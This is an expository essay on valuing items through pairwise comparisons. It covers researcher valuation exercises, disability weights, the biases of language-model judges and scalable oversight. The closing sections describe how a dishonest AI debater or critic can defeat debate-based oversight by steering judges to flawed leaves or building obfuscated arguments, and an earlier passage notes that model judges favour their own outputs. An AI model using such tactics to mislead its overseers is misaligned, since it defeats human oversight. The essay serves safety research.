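In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers each spent an hour or two comparing documents ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*. They ranked the documents fairly similarly but disagreed about how much more valuable one was than another. On average, a researcher's values spanned 7.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but Fin Moorhouse's spanned 5.1 and Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6.

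Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Three of Misha Yagudin's answers together implied that one document was worth 400 times another, but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared them directly. Two of Leech's chains of comparisons between the same pair of documents gave ratios of 10 and 50,000.

Some disagreements were about particular items. Linch Zhang rated one of his own posts as fairly valuable, while Yagudin thought it had very little value. Other disagreements may have arisen because some participants weren't sure what "value" meant. For example, Shannon's paper is worth less if it is credited only with speeding up information theory by some number of years than if it is credited with the whole field.

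One reader thought the huge ratios were easy to justify. By this reader's estimate, a short wiki entry has 100,000 times fewer readers than Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a topic 1,000 times less important and 1,000 times fewer new ideas, for a total difference of 11 orders of magnitude. This argument also chains comparisons, and it assumes that value is proportional to each factor. If value grew only with the square root of the number of readers, the first factor would shrink from 100,000 to about 300.

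### Moss's reanalysis

*Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) reanalyses these answers with the log-ratio model that Singh and colleagues study, and fits a separate set of subjective values for each researcher. The standard deviation of the random error, σ, measures how inconsistent each researcher is and has the same meaning as *s*.

For five of the six researchers, σ was between 0.86 and 1.04, so a single answer was typically off by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Their answers were about as noisy as the family's in Saaty's school example, although the researchers compared things over a far wider range. Yagudin's contradiction, a factor of 12 around a loop of four answers, is not unusual with this much noise.

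Leech's σ was 2.22, a factor of 9 per answer, even though he had tried hard to be consistent. When Moss removed four poorly fitting answers, σ fell to 0.87. Removing anybody's four worst-fitting answers would lower their σ, so this doesn't prove that Leech was as consistent as the rest. But a disagreement between two routes by a factor of 5,000 is too large for ordinary noise, and a slip or a change of mind seems more likely. Moss recommends a form of regression that gives outliers less influence.

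The averaging method also affected the size of the scale. Moss's fitted values for Leech run from about −12 to 8 in natural logs, or 8.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 12.6 in Sempere's results. The difference of nearly four orders therefore seems to have come from how the tool combined Leech's answers.

Moss was impressed by how well the researchers agreed, while Sempere was worried by how much they differed. Moss measured agreement on the log values with a coefficient that equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.70 for the whole group, and between pairs it ranged from 0.40 for Moorhouse and Leech to 0.91 for Leech and Yagudin. These figures are compatible with Sempere's worry because, when values span seven or eight orders of magnitude, researchers can have a coefficient of 0.70 and still typically differ from the group by more than a factor of ten. Estimates that differ this much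 can separate Shannon's paper from a forum comment, but they are not precise enough to choose between two similar grants.

Combining all six researchers' judgments, Moss estimated that Shannon's paper is worth between 44 and 10,740 times as much as *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, the paper used as the unit. Moss doubts that even this interval is right, since some items are probably harder to judge than others and the researchers may have had different ideas of what would have happened without Shannon.

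Moss also advises judges not to aim for consistency, because answers calculated from earlier ones depend on the order of the questions.

### Nine grants

The follow-up was *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022). Six researchers, four of them from the first exercise, valued nine grants made by the foundation Open Philanthropy. They used the Extractor, giving their answers as ranges, and most also filled in a tree. In the tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and the reference grants with one year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

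The two methods often gave ranges that did not overlap, even when the same person evaluated the same grant. If both 90% ranges were equally wide and their errors were independent and followed a bell curve, this would happen only about 2% of the time. The researchers must have been overconfident, or the two methods must have led them to think about different things. Sempere thought the ranges were too narrow and suggested that some people gave a range for a grant's expected value when he wanted one for its actual value.

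About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again, this time by dividing roughly 100 points among them. Their new ranges mostly overlapped. Sempere treats this as weak evidence of accuracy, because people may have shared useful facts or deferred to one another. He had also given everyone a briefing that included some of his own opinions. A second group working separately would be a better test.

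For important decisions, Sempere now prefers to estimate a grant's effect directly in a unit such as the reduction in the risk of human extinction. This still involves chaining. His example for a research centre in Oxford multiplies a 12% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2030, a 30% chance that it is built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it, and a 5-point improvement in the chance that things go well. The product is 0.16%, but Sempere reports 0.081%, apparently because he also multiplied by the 50% starting chance of a good outcome. When he replaced the numbers with ranges, the answer rose to 0.52%. The advantage of this chain is that readers can see and dispute each link.

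### Relative value functions

Both exercises collected judgments as ratios. Ozzie Gooen, who took part in both, proposes storing the results as ratios too. A *relative value function* is a short program that takes the names of any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values.

If every ratio were exact and consistent, recording the ratios would add nothing to a single list of values, because the list would determine them all. Ratios add information when values are uncertain. Suppose giving an average person $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life, because incomes vary and the link between money and health is unclear. Giving them $5 is then worth five times as much, or between 0.005 and 500 minutes. Someone who sees only these two ranges, and treats them as independent, will conclude that $5 is worth between 0.0015 and 17,000 times as much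 as $1, with a 37% chance that $1 is worth more.

The true ratio is close to 5, because whatever makes a dollar worth more or less affects both amounts. In symbols,

Var(log *A* − log *B*) = Var(log *A*) + Var(log *B*) − 2 Cov(log *A*, log *B*).

If the values of the nets and the well are each uncertain by a typical factor of 10, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of 26 when the two are independent. With a correlation of 0.99 the factor is only 1.4.

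The program keeps the correlation by drawing one random value for the uncertain quantity and using that value for every item that depends on the quantity. To compare sums of money with small risks of death, for example, it might value a 0.001% risk of death at minus $10 to minus $10,000, and make a 0.005% risk 4.7 to 5 times as bad. The uncertain dollar figure cancels out of the ratio between the two risks but remains in the ratio between a risk and a sum of money. Four such lines are enough to generate all 16 ratios between four items.

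This suits decisions between similar options, where a shared uncertainty shouldn't affect the choice. Two people who disagree about whether climate projects matter more than nuclear ones may still agree about which climate projects are best. The weakness is that someone has to judge the correlations, and few people could say whether the correlation between the nets and the well is 0.99 or 0.9. If it were 0.9 instead of 0.99, their ratio would be uncertain by a factor of 2.8.

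### Values that depend on context

Ratios can also be inconsistent when nobody has made an error. Suppose the foundation's officer is asked how many wells the mosquito nets are worth. The officer thinks of a malarial region, where the nets are worth 6 and a well 2, and answers 3. Asked how many nets a well is worth, the officer thinks of a dry region, where a well is worth 6 and the nets 3, and answers 2. Consistent answers would multiply to 1, but these multiply to 6.

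Gooen replies that each item needs a precise definition, and that a program can take the context as an input. For example, an item can be defined as "£52 to someone who earns £57,000" instead of "some money". If the foundation will work in only one region, it should use the ratio for that region. If it will serve both regions equally, it can add the values, which gives 9 for the nets and 8 for the well.

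He also points out that many ratios change less with context than the values do. Five dollars is worth roughly five times as much as one dollar to rich and poor people alike. This holds for similar items, but the ratio of a dollar to a risk of death depends heavily on income. The reply also assumes that each item has a fixed value once the context is known. Temkin denies this in his view of the spectrum arguments, because he thinks the relevant considerations depend on which two items are compared.

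### Zero and negative values

A grant that achieves nothing has a value of zero, and no multiple of zero equals the value of a useful grant. Ratios are also ambiguous when items can be harmful. If A is worth −2 and B is worth −1, the ratio is 2, the same as if they were worth 2 and 1, but A is the worse of the two. A ratio of −2 shows that one item is good and the other bad, but not which is which.

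In the grants exercise, some researchers thought certain grants might have done harm and gave them negative values. Sempere was combining estimates by geometric mean, which needs positive numbers. He writes that the negative values "wrought havoc", especially when a grant had both positive and negative estimates.

Averaging ratios can mislead when the denominator is close to zero, even if it is probably positive. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is equally likely to be worth −1, 1 or 3. The possible ratios of A to B are −10, 10 and 3.3, which average about 1.1. But B's average value is 1, so A is worth ten times as much as B in expectation.

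Sempere's solution was to pool the researchers' probability distributions instead of averaging their estimates. This works whether the values are positive or negative, but it gives much more influence to extreme views. If five researchers value a grant at 1 and the sixth values it at 1,000, the geometric mean is 3.2 and the mean of the pooled distribution is 167.5.

Another solution is to store the joint distribution of the two values instead of their ratio. After their discussion, the researchers divided points among the grants, which also allows zeros and negative numbers. Some of the researchers found this less painful than comparing pairs. But with 100 points to divide, an item worth a thousandth of the best one gets almost none, so a small error in its points causes a large error in its ratio to other items.

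### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study, the largest effort to put very unlike things on one scale, avoids ratio questions for most of its data. It estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury, and gives every condition a *disability weight* between 0 (full health) and 1 (a loss as bad as death). The 2013 weights run from 0.003 for mildly impaired distance vision to 0.778 for acute schizophrenia, a factor of about 260.

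Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, surveyed 30,230 people in their homes, by telephone or online. Each respondent read short descriptions of two people's health and chose the healthier person. A computer drew the pairs at random, so the comparison graph was well connected. The 379,492 answers gave each of the 220 conditions about 3,400 comparisons on average.

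Salomon and colleagues fitted a model much like Bradley–Terry, but its scale has no fixed zero or unit. To set these, they used one version of the online survey to ask people to compare the benefits of life-saving and disease-prevention programmes, covering 30 of the conditions. They then fitted a line relating the two sets of results and used it to convert the results for all 220 conditions.

All the weights therefore depend on that line. If its slope were 20% too shallow, it would compress the ratios between mild conditions as a judge with an exponent of 0.8 would, and a true ratio of 17 would come out as about 10. Collecting more answers about who is healthier would not correct this error.

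Researchers have tried other ways to anchor the scale. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* tested a more flexible curve in place of the line, and Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) adopted that approach in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, added "full health" and "being dead" to the list of conditions so that paired comparisons alone could fix both ends of the scale. But almost everyone will call the person in full health healthier, and near-unanimous answers give little information about how much healthier.

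Random error is a small problem at this scale. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) reports that when 7,810 people were asked the first survey question again at the end, only 71% gave the same answer. Repeated choices between gambles are about as unreliable, with 75–85% consistency according to *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026). Yet after the 2013 update doubled the disability survey's sample by adding 30,660 people from four European countries, the new weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones.

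Two sets of weights can be highly correlated and still differ greatly for individual conditions. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* surveyed 37,318 people and found that their weights correlated highly with the 2013 weights, but the weights for 55 of the 226 comparable conditions differed by more than a factor of two. A health ministry deciding between treatments for two of those 55 conditions could reach opposite conclusions depending on which set it used.

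The descriptions had the largest effect. For the 2013 update, Salomon and colleagues rewrote some that had left out an important symptom.

| Condition | Added to the description | 2010 weight | 2013 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hearing loss | Difficulty relating to other people | 0.032 | 0.158 |
| Complete hearing loss | Difficulty relating to other people | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Treated spinal injury below the neck | Incontinence | 0.047 | 0.296 |
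| Treated spinal injury at the neck | Incontinence | 0.369 | 0.589 |

Adding one symptom to the descriptions increased two of these weights more than sixfold. The 95% interval for complete hearing loss in 2010 was 0.020 to 0.052. That interval reflected variation in people's answers, but not the effect of what the description left out.

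## Language models as judges of pairs

The disability surveys needed tens of thousands of respondents, which few projects can afford. Developers who want to rank AI systems or one system's answers now often ask a language model to make the comparisons.

A small model of the judge separates the errors it can make. Suppose answer *i* has log merit *v*ᵢ and length ℓᵢ. The judge favours longer answers with strength *c*, and gives a bonus *o* to whichever answer it reads first. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that it chooses *i* over *j*, when *i* comes first, are

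(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ) + *c*(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ) + *o*.

Repeating the question averages out any randomness in the choice. Repeating it in the same order leaves the order bonus *o* in place, but asking once in each order cancels it, because the bonus changes sign. The length term remains either way and, like any fixed mistake about an item, stays in the ranking however many pairs the judge compares. A judge that favours its own output makes the same kind of error, because it gives its own answers a fixed bonus.

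### Leaderboards with one baseline

AlpacaEval, a leaderboard for chat models, compares every model's answers with those of one baseline model and ranks the models by how often a judge prefers their answers. These comparisons form a star-shaped graph, which has no loops that could reveal a contradiction. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added the missing comparisons for 20 models, showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results.

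With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences among three models' answers were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of the 805 instructions. The rate was highest when the three models were similar in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 20.9% to 22.9%, whichever models were compared. Choosing by coin flip would produce intransitive preferences 25% of the time.

Most of this disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. No three models formed a cycle in their overall win rates, though the rates were not perfectly consistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. That gap is about one and a half times the sampling error for 805 independent questions, so it could be due to chance.

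The rankings still depended heavily on the baseline. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on 61% of places on average. Some of these changes would happen even with a perfectly transitive judge, because sampling error can swap models with similar win rates.

Comparing all 190 pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model removes the need for a baseline. Xu and colleagues checked the result against human votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. They also tried a standard correction for the judge's preference for long answers. The table shows the rank correlation with the human ranking.

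| | One baseline | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No length correction | 81.4% | 85.4% |
| Length correction | 95.0% | 96.4% |

Comparing all pairs added 4 points without the length correction, while correcting the single-baseline ranking for length added 13.6 points. Part of the larger gain arose because the human ranking had also been adjusted for style. The result still fits the formula above, since extra comparisons can't remove a preference for length.

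GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, produced 17% to 44% fewer intransitive cases when it saw each pair in both orders than when it saw each pair once in a random order. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced slightly more. Swapping the order reversed at least one of its three verdicts on over 96% of instructions, so averaging the two orders left many of its preferences near 50%, where a tiny difference decides the winner.

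GPT-4-Turbo produced some intransitive triples even on instructions where swapping the order changed none of its verdicts, so order wasn't the only cause of intransitivity. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the effect of order but made intransitivity more common.

### Two definitions of inconsistency

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines two ways a model judge can contradict itself. *Score-comparison inconsistency* occurs when the judge's separate scores for two answers disagree with its direct comparison of them, including when it gives both answers 4 out of 5 but then prefers one. *Pairwise transitivity inconsistency* covers cycles and broken ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C but A does not tie with C.

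Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its comparisons for 23.3% of pairs, and 15.2% of its sets of five answers contained a transitivity violation. Each set contains ten triples, so if violations were independent, only about 2% of triples or fewer would violate transitivity. Llama-3.2-3B had a violation in 54.7% of its sets of five.

TrustJudge reduces both kinds of inconsistency by using the probabilities the judge assigns to its possible verdicts. Suppose a judge assigns one answer a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5, and another answer a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both answers, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

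The usual method shows the judge each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdict changes. TrustJudge instead adds the probabilities from both orders and picks the option with the higher total. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 45% when B comes first, the usual method records a tie, but TrustJudge picks A.

With these changes, score conflicts for Llama-3.1-70B fell to 14.9% and violations in sets of five fell to 4.4%. Its agreement with human-checked preferences rose much less, from 80.4% to 81.6%. This gain is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues count every tie as wrong when the reference has a winner, so breaking ties by coin flip would also raise the score.

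### Consistent judges and stable rankings

A ranking can also change from one run to the next. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured this separately from cycles, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models chose which of two households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis, or which of two patients arriving at an emergency department, should have priority.

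They measured consistency with Kendall and Smith's 1940 coefficient, which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. Scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. For large groups, the share of triples that form a cycle is about a quarter of 1 minus the score, so roughly 2% to 5% of triples were cyclic.

Llama was the most consistent model on all four datasets, in that its judgments formed the fewest cycles, but Qwen gave the most stable rankings. Among 698 families, about 3% of Llama's triples and 5% of Qwen's were cyclic. Two Qwen runs put 96.5% of pairs of families in the same order, compared with 94% for Llama. A judge can give very stable rankings despite its cycles if it repeats the same ones in every run. If it instead produces a new transitive order each time, its rankings are useless even though each run is perfectly consistent.

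Pokharel and colleagues suggest first comparing every pair among about 30 cases. Many cycles mean the judge is unreliable, and more data from it won't help. If there are few cycles but rankings differ between runs, more comparisons are needed. They also warn that neither measure can detect a judge's bias if it is perfectly consistent.

One of their conclusions doesn't follow from the data. The share of cyclic triples stayed constant as they included more people but fell quickly in their Bradley–Terry simulation, so they infer that the models' errors don't depend on how far apart two cases are in the way Bradley–Terry assumes. But the smaller groups were random samples of the larger ones, so a random triple from a smaller group is also a random triple from the larger one, and the share would stay constant on average for any judge.

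### Why close pairs dominate the error rates

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured the effect of distance directly. Six models compared 200 school texts for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality, judging each pair in both orders. The reference rankings came from human ratings. These are the results for five of the models on the school texts.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter of pairs | Rank correlation with humans |
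|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on 78% of pairs when the two texts swapped places, always choosing the one it read first, yet its ranking was about as accurate as GPT-5.4-nano's. This order bias turned most close pairs into ties, which reduced accuracy only slightly, and the remaining verdicts were enough to sort the texts roughly.

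In the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes on close pairs do little harm because reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by the log ratio of the two merits. That change is 0.1 for a ratio of 1.1 and 3.0 for a ratio of 20, so a mistake on the second pair counts about 30 times as heavily against the true ranking. Brocai and Becker also simulated judges that all agreed with humans on 60% of pairs. The rankings were much worse when the disagreements fell on pairs that were far apart in merit.

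Across the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, overall consistency correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.56, which was not statistically significant. The correlation was 0.90 for the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart and 0.25 for the closest quarter. Twelve data points from six small models are too few to be conclusive, but they give little support to choosing a judge by its overall consistency.

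None of the judges produced a strict cycle. Every transitivity violation involved a tie, and most followed the pattern of Luce's coffee drinker, who can't tell neighbouring cups apart but can tell the first from the last. TrustJudge's repairs therefore probably mostly improve verdicts on close pairs, which matter least to a broad ranking. They matter more on a leaderboard of nearly equal models, where most pairs are close.

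### Judging research proposals

Accuracy is much lower when models judge which research is worth doing. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and the other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%. Human researchers scored an estimated 77%.

The researcher who labeled each pair was strongly confident in the label after discussing the proposals with a colleague, and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A judge that gets many such clear-cut pairs wrong will produce a poor ranking.

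Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance, but that result could be luck. The 19 models averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, close to the 5.2 points expected from flipping a coin for each of the 92 pairs. The best of 19 independent coin-flippers would score about 60% on average. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, which is some evidence of real ability.

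The 77% human agreement rate applies to an unusually clear set of pairs, since researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs before any discussion or filtering. The labels can also be wrong. If the researchers who supplied the labels and those who checked them were equally accurate and made independent errors, 77% agreement would mean that each was right 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 87% on TASTE, and a judge scoring 60% would be right about 64% of the time.

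Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading could fix. In 23%, they had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalize. In another 21%, they weighted or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently, and it is doubtful whether that counts as error. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' announcement objected that about ten minutes per proposal was too little for the researchers to form a considered opinion, and that the models used too little computation to form one.

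### What 60% accuracy means for a chain

Suppose a judge compares items in a chain and ranks each one above the next. The table assumes that the items' true order is random, errors are independent, and the judge is equally accurate on close and distant pairs.

| | 60% accuracy | 77% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that ten judgments are all right | 0.6% | 7% |
| First item really is better than the last, two links | 57% | 70% |
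| First item really is better than the last, ten links | 57% | 69% |
| Direct comparison of the first and last items | 60% | 77% |

A chain of comparisons leaves the order of its two ends less certain than a direct comparison would, but lengthening the chain hardly reduces that certainty further. The first link suggests that the first item is good in general, the last link suggests that the last item is poor, and the links in between add almost nothing. In the evenly spaced chain of ratio judgments described earlier, the order of the ends became nearly certain because the judge could measure each gap and the gaps added up. A judge that is right 60% of the time regardless of the gap gives no information about the gap's size.

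### What repetition can repair

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority answer can help one judge much more than another, even if both are right 60% of the time. If a judge has an independent 60% chance of being right each time it answers, the majority of 25 answers is right 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers is right 98% of the time. If a judge always gives the same answer to a given pair, and that answer is right for 60% of pairs, repetition leaves its accuracy at 60%.

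A single accuracy figure can't distinguish these cases, but reordering the options or repeating the question can. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 machine-learning papers to separate *unstable choice* from *stable divergence*, where a model keeps choosing a different direction than the source paper's authors did. When models diverged, they repeatedly favored scaling and generalization. More repetitions would only confirm that preference, and the study doesn't treat those authors' choices as necessarily right.

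TASTE contains both kinds of error. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The reported scores already average over both orders and two versions of the prompt, so further repetition would remove less error. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to score lower, even after averaging, perhaps because a model that cannot tell which proposal is better is easily influenced by their order.

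The systematic error came from the question that each proposal was written to answer. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still gave this too much weight. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question, though this is a small sample. Asking the models again with the question visible would have repeated the error.

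A model judge's preference for its own output is harder to remove, because hiding the author's name doesn't hide the style. Pokharel and colleagues list this preference among the known failings of model judges, along with sensitivity to order and a preference for wordy answers. GPT-4-Turbo both judged and competed in Xu and colleagues' tournament. A fixed bonus for its own answers would have raised its rank without creating cycles. The simplest remedy is to leave a judge out of comparisons that involve its own answers, though the judge may also favour closely related models.

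Giving the judge more information doesn't always help either. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents read a new paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and predicted the results. Their predictions beat a simple base rate, but their own reading and search did not measurably improve those predictions over those of the same model used as a plain judge. *rTaste* also found no evidence that the experiment they selected was better than the first one they wrote.

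### Models that score one another

Using several models as judges reduces biases that differ between them. EigenBench, a method from 2025, has models score one another against a written set of values and combines the scores with an eigenvector. Each judge's opinion counts in proportion to the score that the judge itself receives. If *T*ᵢⱼ is the share of its approval that judge *i* gives to model *j*, the final scores satisfy

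*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*T*ᵢⱼ.

This is circular, but the equation has a unique solution as long as approval links all the models together. The calculation resembles Rank Centrality's random walk.

Suppose three models judge one another, and none scores itself.

| Judge | Approval for A | Approval for B | Approval for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | – |
| **Equal weights** | **0.30** | **0.57** | **0.13** |
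| **Eigenvector** | **0.38** | **0.45** | **0.17** |

With equal weights, B leads by 0.27 because C strongly prefers B over A. The eigenvector reduces C's weight from one-third to one-sixth because A and B both rate C poorly, and B's lead shrinks to 0.07.

The method needs no correct answers, so it suits values that people disagree about. Discounting C is sensible if C applies the written values badly. But the scores would be the same if C were the only model applying them properly, and A and B shared a preference for long, confident answers.

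## Oversight built from small judgments

Nobody can read a million lines of code or a thousand research papers and reliably judge the whole. Scalable oversight usually divides such a task into parts small enough to judge, then combines the verdicts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of an AI system sets goals for other parts, could help. Researchers proposed three further methods in 2018. In *amplification*, a person answers a hard question by giving pieces of it to copies of a model, and the model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. In *recursive reward modelling*, people train models to predict human preferences, and those models help evaluate more capable ones. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them.

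All three methods turn one judgment into a tree. The original question is the root, each question branches into smaller ones, and the overseer judges the *leaves*, where the branching stops.

### When every part must be right

A proof is correct only if all its steps are. Suppose a question splits into three, and each of those splits into three again, for four levels, which gives 81 leaves. If the overseer judges each leaf correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 81 judgments are right is 0.99⁸¹, or about 0.44.

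Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, adds the errors that occur when answers are put back together. If each question splits into *b* parts and the combining step works with probability *c*, the reliability of a tree of depth *d* is

*r*(*d*) = *c* × *r*(*d* − 1)ᵇ.

The tree with 81 leaves has 40 combining steps. If each step is also 99% reliable, the root is right 30% of the time. In Aksu's example, the leaves are right 55% of the time and the combining steps 90%. Reliability drops to 15% after one level and 0.3% after two.

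These figures assume independent errors. Without that assumption, the chance that all 81 leaves are right could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.99.

Splitting a task into smaller ones can improve accuracy even when errors carry over into the final answer. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, had the language model Llama 3 70B pick out one letter from each word in a list and join the letters together. The model either worked through the whole list several times and chose the most consistent answer, or split the list, solved the pieces and merged them. Splitting didn't help with short lists, but it became the more accurate method somewhere between 20 and 50 words, or between 10 and 20 when the prompt contained only general examples. Errors in the pieces often carried over into the merged answer,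 although the model could repair some of them while merging.

### A check at every node

Aksu's remedy is to check each answer before it moves up the tree. A check accepts a correct answer with probability β and a wrong one with probability α. By Bayes' rule, acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by Λ = β/α. If a check accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, Λ is 4. An answer with a 55% chance of being correct has odds of 1.22. Passing the check raises those odds to 4.9, which is an 83% chance.

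The whole tree will be right at least 99% of the time if each of its 121 nodes has an error rate below 0.01/121, or about 0.008%. Starting from 55% accuracy, a node needs seven such checks in a row to reach that rate. A correct answer passes all seven only 21% of the time, so each node needs about nine attempts, and the tree needs over a thousand attempts in total.

Aksu proves that the number of checks per node grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. He concludes that a tree can stay reliable at any depth if and only if every node has an informative check, meaning one with Λ above 1.

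That condition is not enough, because the proof also assumes a supply of checks with independent errors. If the seven checks are one model giving the same verdict seven times, they count as one check. Each node then stays 83% likely to be right, and the chance that the whole tree is right is about one in six billion. Aksu acknowledges that checks which reread the same evidence add little. Very weak checks also help little in this scheme. A check that accepts 55% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones is informative, but each node would need 97 of them, and almost no correct answer would pass them all.

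Proof checkers in mathematics almost never accept a wrong proof, so Λ is very large and one check is enough. No comparable checker exists for judging whether an experiment was worth running.

### When errors add up instead

Many trees don't need every leaf to be right. If the 81 leaves are equally weighted pass-or-fail items on a rubric, one wrong verdict moves the score by 1.2 percentage points.

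In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) prove a related result about training. Their example is an AI system that learns to write long essays for a reviewer who can judge only short texts. A high-level policy chooses the arguments, and low-level policies write them up. If an essay has ten arguments of 100 words each, the reviewer never has to judge more than 100 words at a time.

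Suppose the reviewer gives each passage a numerical score, and the essay's value is the sum of those scores. Training also gives a large bonus for completing the argument that the high-level policy asked for. Without the bonus, a passage could score well but leave the essay at a point from which the next argument doesn't follow. Yan and Lipton prove that, in this setting, the essay's total shortfall from the best achievable score is at most the sum of the shortfalls on its parts, plus a term that becomes negligible per essay as training continues. This result doesn't require the reviewer to judge the outline.

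Ordinal feedback, in which the reviewer says only which of two passages is better, is less useful. If each comparison is between passages that develop the same argument, the answers never show whether one argument is worth more than another. The comparison graph is in separate pieces, as it would be if the foundation's officer compared the nets only with the well and the meals only with the library. Yan and Lipton prove that, for any deterministic learning method, there are cases where the shortfall never shrinks, however many passages the reviewer compares.

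The reviewer may therefore have to compare outlines too, either by imagining each argument written up perfectly or by allowing for how well the system currently writes. Imagining perfect writing is easier, but it biases the comparison while the system still writes badly. Halving the error from limited feedback on passages then takes 16 times as many passage comparisons, instead of 4 times as many with the harder method.

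Yan and Lipton assume that every goal is achievable, and they measure success against the best essay the available goals allow. They also assume that the reviewer can score a short passage accurately. But the tenth argument in an essay may contradict the second, and a reviewer who reads only the tenth would miss this.

### Debate follows one path

A debate judge doesn't have to check every step of an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which one model submits a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version.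 The judge only has to check which version is installed.

In the tree with 81 leaves, a debate goes down four levels and the judge rules on one leaf. If the critic always knows which branch contains the flaw, a wrong argument loses 99% of the time. A critic who picks the right branch 90% of the time at each level reaches the flaw in 66% of debates, and one who guesses at random reaches it in one debate out of 81.

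A dishonest critic can defeat a correct argument by steering the debate towards a leaf that the judge will get wrong. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each of the 81 leaves, at least one such leaf exists 56% of the time. A critic who could find it would win all those debates, so a correct argument would survive only 44% of the time, the same as when the judge had to get every leaf right. The reliability of debate therefore depends on the judge's accuracy on the leaves that critics choose, which may be much lower than the judge's average accuracy.

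### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human judges and debaters, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has factored it. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number *X* and that there are none above it. At least one of these is false, but an opponent who reliably knew which one to dispute could factor the number, so the opponent can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

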